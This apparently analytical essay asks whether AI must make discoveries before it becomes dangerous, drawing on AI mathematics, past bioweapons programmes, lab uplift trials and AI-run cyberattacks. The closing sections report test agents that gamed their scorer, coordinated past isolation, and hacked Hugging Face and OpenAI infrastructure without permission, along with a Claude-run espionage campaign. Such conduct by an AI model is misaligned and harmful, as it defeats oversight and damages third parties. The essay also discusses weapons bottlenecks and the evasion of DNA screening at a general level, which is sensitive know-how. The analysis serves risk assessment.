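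Either answer would weaken the skeptic's argument. If the proof contains a major new idea, premise 1 is false even on a demanding definition of discovery. If it is an enormous assembly of known techniques, then sheer quantity of work was enough to overcome an obstacle that experts thought would take new mathematics. A system without new ideas might overcome other obstacles in the same way, at least where it can check its own work and failed attempts have few consequences.

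The skeptic's one fair reply is that Claude didn't work alone. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he hadn't mastered. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, hasn't decided whether to pay him, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A model that needs an expert to choose the direction might be unable to run a long plan alone. But that limit is less reassuring if the danger is a human plotter, who can choose the direction himself.

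### Which came first

If companies had found their models dangerous well before any model discovered anything, that would count against using discovery as a test of danger. The main dates are these:

| Date | Danger rating | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve finds a faster way to do large matrix multiplications |
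| Late 2025 | | An AI system finds a new result in quantum physics |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | |
| By July 2026 | | GPT-5.6 Sol solves the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity | AI has helped with three problems from established lists |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI publishes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
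| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, rated High in AI self-improvement | |
| November 20, 2026 | | Alpöge announces the Riemann proof |

Whether dangerous capability or novel discovery came first depends on what counts as each. Anthropic's safeguards came more than a year before AI solved a famous open problem, but in the same month as AlphaEvolve's more modest result. Someone who ignores precautionary ratings and counts modest discoveries will conclude that discovery came first.

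The two columns also have different standards of proof. Mathematicians accept a theorem only after somebody has checked it, a much stricter standard than a precautionary rating has to meet. Ratings would therefore tend to come first even if both abilities had grown at the same pace.

Announcement dates can also mislead. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at the High level for self-improvement. The model launched on November 17, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Alpöge announced his proof three days later, but he says he found it before the launch, late on November 15, using a version of Claude that Anthropic kept for internal use.

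Knowing the exact dates when models crossed a danger threshold and a discovery threshold still wouldn't settle the dispute. A general rise in ability could carry models past the two thresholds in either order, depending on how high each one is set. Similarly, a growing child can reach the light switch before the top shelf because the switch is lower.

### Refuted test or early indicator

Refuting the discovery test requires a model that was clearly dangerous and clearly unable to discover anything. The best candidates are from early 2026, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High only as a precaution. Most of the early ratings also concern help given to people, who can deal with surprises themselves. If those ratings are right, a model can be dangerous when people use it before it makes any important discovery, but the ratings don't measure whether it could carry out a large plan alone.

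A defender of the test can point out that Sol and Astra both received a serious cybersecurity rating and contributed to new mathematics, which fits the idea that discovery and the ability to do harm grew together. But a few models from two companies can't show how close the link is, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

An *early* indicator must also give warning in time. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. But the proof came eleven weeks after OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cyber danger. A more modest milestone, such as AlphaEvolve's, would have given over a year's notice,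 but it would have been hard to know in advance that it was the right indicator.

Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model that can prove great theorems might struggle to plan a wedding. A skeptic can accept this and still consistently hold that general ability requires discovery, because discovery could be necessary for general ability without being sufficient. But current models have made discoveries, so the skeptic needs other evidence that these models lack general ability.

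## What held back past chemical and biological weapons programmes

People tried to make chemical and biological weapons long before AI could help them, and most of them did badly. If they failed because they needed something that nobody had discovered, their record supports the path reading. But if they lacked skill, good organization or the will to kill on a large scale, an AI that had never discovered anything might still have helped them.

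### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should cause it. In 1990 and 1993, his followers released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax, but apparently harmed nobody. They then released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

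*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes from interviews with its former leaders and letters they wrote. The cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons and kept returning to biology after each failure, so a lack of money or intent doesn't explain why the biological programme failed. The cult also didn't need a scientific discovery, because Soviet scientists had already made a weapon from anthrax.

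The cult did lack the right skill. Its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology, but anthrax and botulinum toxin both come from bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, said at its launch that the work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". He contrasted this with chemical weapons, which someone with suitable training can make by following a recipe.

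The cult was also badly run. Global Security Newswire reports that the leaders in charge of weapons projects exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Members also spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines. The police were very slow to pursue the cult, but even their occasional actions set it back. When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

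Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the cult's biological weapons programme had more than enough problems to make it fail. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, Bleek expects in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, exposed its own members, and spread the material too poorly to hurt many other people. Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded instead that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

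Even the sarin attacks probably fell short of severe harm, unless a large share of the people who became ill were gravely injured. Jonathan Tucker, who edited *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies on such attacks, judged that a conventional bombing of the subway would probably have killed more people. Aum shows that a private group can kill with a known chemical weapon, but not that it can kill thousands. One eccentric cult is also weak evidence about how other groups would do with biological weapons, and Bleek warns that a later group may be less inept.

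### Skill that documents don't carry

The "hands-on feel" that Endo lacked is a kind of tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, gave an example from physics in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The procedure involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting Russian showed his British colleagues that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin, not animal grease. The British scientists then practiced for about a year before they could match his results.

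In this example, the British scientists lacked two kinds of knowledge. One was the tip about skin oil, which anyone could have published in a sentence. The other came with practice, and they needed a year of it even after they had heard the tip and watched an expert. They might also have given up sooner if they hadn't seen that the result was possible.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that a weapons programme's success depends on how people organize and manage the work and how well they get along, as well as on what they know. Some of the knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. Some works only in one place, because the water, supplies and equipment are different elsewhere. The knowledge also fades if nobody uses it.

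She thinks officials overlooked all this because they reasoned from nuclear weapons, where the first great obstacle is getting the uranium or plutonium. Biologists can legitimately get most of what they need, so officials concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. But living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings and in how people handle them, and experience with one organism is of limited use with another. When she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he first said it would be easy, but he changed his mind after she had him go through the stages one by one.

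### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had far more expertise than Aum. Its program was by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and it was expanding in 1972, when the government signed a treaty banning such weapons. Even so, leading virologists who joined a new Soviet institute in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists to teach them. American scientists, who had started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades.

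She also describes how the designers of a Soviet anthrax weapon handed it over to another institute for production, sending a sample and 400 pages of documents. The second institute tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to help in person, but the work still took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

This is strong evidence that access to information is not enough, because the second institute had state funding, professional staff and far better instructions than any terrorist could find in a library. But it is only one case, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts from the history of a secret program, so it can't show how often such transfers went smoothly.

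Soviet leaders did want new science. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the program describes a secret project, Ferment, to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. But according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the engineered strains never got past the exploratory stage, while several known agents went into bombs. Her figures for five biological programs are below. The amounts come from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable.

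| Program | Time and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Bombs with several known agents |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
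| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | No working biological weapon |

The two richest programmes did best, so money and time helped. With both, scientists could spend years learning from their mistakes, which a small group in hiding can rarely do.

### Secrecy and loyalty

Secrecy makes learning harder because a covert programme keeps its members ignorant of one another's work. A scientist who is stuck may never find out that a colleague has already solved the problem. The Soviet authorities deliberately limited contact between their institutes, which caused trouble when one institute had to produce what another had designed.

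A secret programme also needs people who won't defect, and they aren't always the people who know the most. In South Africa's programme, a dentist loyal to its head ran one of the facilities at one point. In the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes, people who feared punishment for failure reported false results.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer on Hear This Idea reasonably worried that if past programs failed because cults and dictators are bad managers, the next one might have a good manager and succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy itself creates the conflict between loyalty and competence, so a better manager would face it too. That is probably right, but a better manager could still avoid some of Aum's mistakes, such as rewarding people for good news.

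### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and sickening 17. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Investigators had traced the spores to a batch Ivins created and maintained, according to the official summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, as the FBI notes, so no court tested the evidence.

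If the FBI is right, one man did what Aum couldn't do with thousands of members and millions of dollars. He had years of practice with the right organism and a legitimate laboratory. He didn't have to recruit anyone or share information across a secret organization. The disease he used had been known to doctors for more than a century.

The toll may have been low because of the attacker's intentions. He mailed letters to a few prominent people, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to kill as many as possible. But nobody knows whether he could have carried out a much larger attack, which might have required skills he didn't have.

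### Known agents were enough, but known facts were not

Nobody in these cases needed a new discovery before they could kill people, so the history gives very little support to the view that dangerous capability requires one. Sarin and anthrax were long known when these attackers used them, and the United States and the Soviet Union both filled bombs with known agents. The Soviet scientists who tried to go beyond known agents achieved less.

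A skeptic can fairly answer that no terrorist has caused severe harm with such weapons, but there have been so few attempts that it's hard to tell how much of this is due to difficulty and how much to lack of interest. Milton Leitenberg's *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, none had happened. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the 2001 letters.

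The sign reading fits the evidence better. The second Soviet institute had complete instructions for a weapon that already existed, yet it repeatedly ran into problems the instructions didn't cover. None seems to have required a new scientific concept, but somebody had to notice each one and find a way around it. A system that couldn't cope with unfamiliar obstacles would have been of little use there, however much it had read. An AI that does well on unfamiliar computer games might do better, but a laboratory is a harder place to learn, because a failed attempt can waste months and may leave no clue to what went wrong.

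### What an AI adviser would have to supply

Aum's biological programme needed more than additional facts to succeed. An adviser would have had to recognize that Endo had the wrong training, that the product didn't work, and that his colleagues' reports were too optimistic. An AI would have had no reason to fear Asahara's anger, but it would have known only what the members told or showed it, and they were already misleading their leader.

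AI would then have had to help people with poor laboratory skills do the work, and researchers disagree about whether it can. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI give too much weight to written knowledge and too little to tacit knowledge and to fitting the stages of a programme together. Harvard's Belfer Center expects language models to help users diagnose problems and to replace some knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

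*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and warns that trust in the tacit-knowledge barrier may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work without belonging to a weapons programme. But he worked with chemicals, and Danzig argued that recipes work much better for chemistry than for bacteria.

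The sapphire story suggests a middle position. An AI could pass on the tip about skin oil if somebody had written it down, and might even guess it if nobody had. It could perhaps shorten the year of practice by commenting on each attempt, but it couldn't do the practice for the user unless it also controlled capable laboratory robots. Trials with novices can measure how much it shortens the learning.

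Because Aum faced several obstacles in a row, it matters a great deal how many of them the help addresses. Suppose a plan has five stages, and a group has a 20% chance of getting through each. Its overall chance is about 1 in 3,000. An adviser who solves one stage completely raises that to 1 in 625, while one who raises the chance at every stage to 50% raises it to about 1 in 32. So a model that is moderately useful throughout could be much more dangerous than one that solves a single stage completely. The stages aren't independent, since bad management would hurt all of them, but that makes help with every stage more valuable.

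An AI could also reduce the conflict between loyalty and competence, since a secret group could consult one model instead of recruiting several specialists. This assumes that the model's safeguards don't block the group's requests and that its developer doesn't notice them.

The effect of help also depends on who gets it. Libya bought equipment for enriching uranium and left it in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it. Ivins, if he was guilty, needed no adviser. An AI would make the most difference to people who have some scientific training and want to kill on a large scale, but would fail without help.

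Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could take over an expert's judgment of whether cells look healthy. She says she would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably. Such a technology might well require a real discovery, which makes it the best case in this history for the path reading. But she also says it would remove only one of the obstacles, and the Soviet and American programs built weapons without it.

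## Trials of AI help with known and novel weapons

Past weapons programs mostly got stuck on practical work, so one way to test whether AI would help is to see how far beginners get in a laboratory when they use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, in which 153 people took part in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

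### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and hardly any had worked in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks, they came in for four hours on weekdays to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

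The participants received a goal for each task but no training in methods, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The trial tested models including Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Opus 4, one of the models that had prompted the early precautions.

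The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seems to have helped people grow cells, and those who had it succeeded about six days sooner. But among all participants, the difference in success at growing cells fell just short of statistical significance.

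Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, though the researchers put the probability that it helped at about 85%.

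If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. For completing all three core tasks in the trial, the same analysis estimated a multiplier of only 1.3, and that estimate is just as uncertain.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

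The trial gives good evidence that the models of mid-2025 couldn't turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virus-maker in eight weeks. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed, even though the researchers gave them a working laboratory and all the materials. If these people were typical, the true success rate with AI was probably below about 13%.

A plotter might be more determined than a typical undergraduate, and he could study at night, which the trial forbade. He could also recruit several people and rely on whoever proved good at the work. But he would have to set up his own laboratory and get materials without attracting attention. He would also have to join the separate steps into one project, which none of the participants had to do.

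Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Videos can evidently pass on some tacit knowledge. This partly supports Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge as a barrier, although the internet group overcame much of it without AI.

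Brent and McKelvey also worry that poor benchmarks create a false sense of security. In this trial, the benchmarks instead overstated the risk. The models had done very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts, but gave beginners only modest help with lab work.

How far these results apply to the models of 2026 depends on why people failed. They failed partly because the models made mistakes. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, though Hong and colleagues note that newer specialized tools make fewer such errors. The way people used the models also played a part. Two in five never uploaded a picture, and people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. A better model might not help someone who doesn't know what to ask, although people are also getting more practice with AI.

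Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, which could raise suspicions about a reassuring result, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Most evidence about these models comes from exercises in which people write plans that experts grade.

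### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, in one trial on writing virology laboratory instructions and another on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, people using the model averaged 4.3 critical errors in their instructions, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions. In the planning trial, the graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

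A third fewer critical errors is a substantial improvement between models released about two months apart. But one critical error may be enough to ruin a project, so going from about seven errors to about four may not make success much more likely.

In February, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6 could not yet help even well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. By June, the company thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could help such groups significantly. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this judgment.

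In one trial, five teams planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least help in acquiring and producing the agent, stages where past programs ran into trouble. All five teams settled on the same general class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

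In another test, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical weapon with the model, and three worked with only the internet. The chemists with the model did considerably better, and some of their plans looked plausible on paper. But they had to check its arithmetic by hand, and the model presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

Experts who probed the model's abilities described it as very good at mastering the literature and connecting different fields. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. These are informed opinions, but the experts also graded the feasibility of attack scenarios they had helped to write, which may have made their grades too generous.

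### Generalists against specialists

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. All six teams used Mythos 5, and independent experts graded the plans.

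Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce such plans without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better. A random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

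Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic repeated the exercise for it with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

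The order changed between the two exercises, but the gap was small both times. This makes it more believable that the model made up for much of the missing specialist knowledge, but it didn't make up for all of it. For example, the specialists noticed that several resistance genes could interfere with one another, which the model hadn't mentioned.

"Generalist" is also a relative term here, since these people had doctorates in biology and a partner who knew how to get good answers from a model. The exercise suggests that AI can help one scientist do another scientist's job, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could help a beginner. Nobody grew any plants, so the exercise didn't test whether the plans would have worked.

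### Why Anthropic withheld CB-2

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not yet replace rare experts in the way its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons requires, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It gave two main reasons.

The model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge", but reviewers rarely found its approaches truly new. When it did go beyond the literature, the participants needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.

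The other was poor strategic judgment. The model tended to build on whatever the user proposed, and it sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. It also tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it did not account for how errors accumulate over a long project.

Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses, and Anthropic reported two more. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, an error that only someone who knows the field is likely to notice. It also misjudged how much detail a task needed, gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and wrote plans that ignored the limits on space and staff that users had given it.

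Only the shortage of original ideas concerns discovery. The other weaknesses would also hinder someone making a weapon that has existed for decades. They fit fairly well with the view that a lack of discoveries is a sign of wider weakness, because a system that can't tell when its plan is failing will do badly at any long project. But Anthropic observed these weaknesses of judgment directly, so nobody has to infer them from a lack of discoveries.

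Anthropic's assessment also counts against the path reading. The company thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, even though the model rarely has new ideas. The experts can supply the ideas, so even if a weapon requires a discovery, the AI doesn't have to make that discovery itself. However, this is the company's judgment, and nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory.

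### A design test and an outside review

The models looked more inventive when the problem was narrow and had a numerical score. In a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, they received a set of RNA sequences with scores for an undisclosed property. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 of the top people in the American job market for this work.

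On average, Mythos 5 did better than three-quarters of those people, and the best of its eight designs beat the best human one. Its sequences were new, at least in the sense that they weren't in the data it had received. In this kind of task, a model can learn a pattern from examples and then search for something that fits it. Planning a weapons program is different because there is no numerical measure of which broad approach is workable.

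Independent reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but they objected that the decision depends heavily on the opinions of a few people. Only three chemists rated the model. Two thought it was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it zero. Replacing one of them could change the overall result.

The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test underestimated the model. It allowed the model about $50 of computing per attempt, at list prices, and they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. They were more troubled that Anthropic had published no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, although it had asked METR to examine the model's ability to do AI research.

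This criticism seems fair, since Anthropic is judging its own model and an outside check matters most when the evidence is a matter of opinion. Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident than it would like, because its experts tested a version without safeguards that may have had worse judgment than the final one. Despite its conclusion, it gave both Mythos models stricter biological safeguards than it had given weaker models.

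### New designs from specialized models

Other AI models learn from genetic sequences, proteins or molecules instead of ordinary text. They can't run a project or discuss one, but they have produced novel designs.

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment with software they normally used to look for safe drugs. When they rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it, the software generated about 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons and others appeared to be new. The researchers didn't make any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted.

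In 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. It had started from a phage that biologists have studied for decades and had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the models' training data.

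The result shows that AI can design a new virus that works, though about 95% of the designs failed. The researchers could find the successes because phages are safe and quick to test on bacteria in a dish. Measuring how a new human disease spreads in the same way would require infecting people.

Another 2025 study, led by Microsoft scientists, tested the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. The researchers used AI to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer, changing their sequences while trying to preserve their function. Some programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers alerted the developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

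The study found a real weakness in the screening, but it did not show that the altered toxins would work, because the researchers made none of the proteins. Changing a protein can easily stop it from working. Anthropic has had the same problem with an automatic test of whether its models can design viral DNA that gets past screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, but Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing score means a design would function.

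A group with a weapon design on a computer still has to make the weapon, find out whether it works, produce enough of it and deliver it to the victims. Aum Shinrikyo failed at several of these stages with agents that other people had already made to work. A group with a new design would face the same stages without knowing whether success was possible.

These models also make it harder to treat novel output as a sign of general ability. The 2022 drug software proposed thousands of molecules that may never have existed, but it couldn't have ordered a chemical or noticed that an experiment had gone wrong. It's reasonable to object that an untested molecule isn't a discovery, but then the software mostly lacked evidence, which a more creative program wouldn't have supplied.

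### Help for people who can check it

AI's best-documented use is helping people with scientific training read and plan. Several exercises and many expert reviewers support this, although nearly all of the evidence comes from work on paper that Anthropic organized. The evidence that AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work is weaker because it comes mainly from one trial of older models, which found a modest and uncertain effect. For novel weapons, the public evidence consists of expert opinions and computer designs. AI has helped create new, working viruses, but these are phages that are harmless to people.

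Training matters so much because models still make serious mistakes and don't reliably catch them. Suppose an AI-written plan contains four errors, any of which would ruin it. An expert who catches each error 90% of the time has about a 66% chance of catching all four. A beginner who catches each one 30% of the time has less than a 1% chance. The plan is therefore useful to the expert but nearly worthless to the beginner, who needed more help.

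Anthropic saw something like this with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch its errors, while others included them in their plans. The model usually corrected itself when someone objected, so it often had the knowledge to fix a mistake but didn't apply it until challenged.

This protection could weaken without any scientific breakthrough. A second copy of the model could check the first one's work, though it might miss the same errors. Anthropic expects better software and prompting to reduce some of the errors, but says the model's shortage of ideas and some gaps in its knowledge remained even after persistent effort. For a group that wants to make a known weapon, the shortage of ideas would matter much less than the model's ability to notice its own mistakes.

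## What was new in cyberattacks carried out by AI

AI has already broken into real computer networks, while most of the evidence about biological weapons still comes from exercises on paper. Part of the reason may be that hacking gives faster feedback, which helps a system that makes frequent mistakes. A hacker can often tell within seconds whether a stolen password works, but it can take months to find out that a plan for a biological weapon doesn't.

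An attack can be new in several ways. The attackers may have new tools or know of a flaw that nobody else has noticed. They may combine old tools and known flaws in a new way. Or they may do familiar things faster and against more targets, which requires no discovery.

### A spying campaign with ordinary tools

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

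People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and which stolen data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, which no human hacker could do.

The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks. The software it wrote itself mostly connected Claude to these programs, and Anthropic says the work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude found weaknesses in the targets and wrote code to exploit them, but Anthropic doesn't describe any of these weaknesses as zero-days. Judging by the published account, what was new was how much of the work Claude did and how quickly.

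The model also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors didn't stop the group from breaking in, perhaps because a false password is quick to test.

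Anthropic infers that less experienced, less well-funded groups may now be able to carry out large attacks like this one. That may be true, but GTG-1002 is weak evidence for it, since Anthropic also describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and outsiders can't check most of its account. The campaign is evidence that a serious break-in doesn't require a novel discovery. But spying on a few organizations falls far short of severe harm, so the campaign doesn't show that a catastrophe could happen without one.

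### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. The agents rarely gave up, and some that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

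OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

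The agents used both old and new methods. They found login details left exposed on the internet and used public web services in ways that OpenAI calls creative. They also found and exploited a zero-day in a product from the software company JFrog and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, agents adapted a published method for exploiting a known flaw to the machine they were on.

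SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals soon after the first disclosures, sums up the attack: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." OpenAI later took a similar view, writing that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but make attackers much more capable. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by the victim, Hugging Face, describes an intrusion that an AI system drove from beginning to end, unlike anything the company had handled before.

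Each type of step can fairly be called "mundane", since hackers have long used exposed passwords and unknown flaws, but the way the agents organized themselves was less so. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR thinks the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

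People have always divided up work and made sacrifices for a group, so this involved no new concept. But OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a collection of AI agents attacked without permission. The attack also makes Karnofsky's assumption about easy coordination between copies more believable. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative control across several.

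Hundreds of agents got past a series of unfamiliar obstacles to attack Hugging Face, and METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack was unnecessary.

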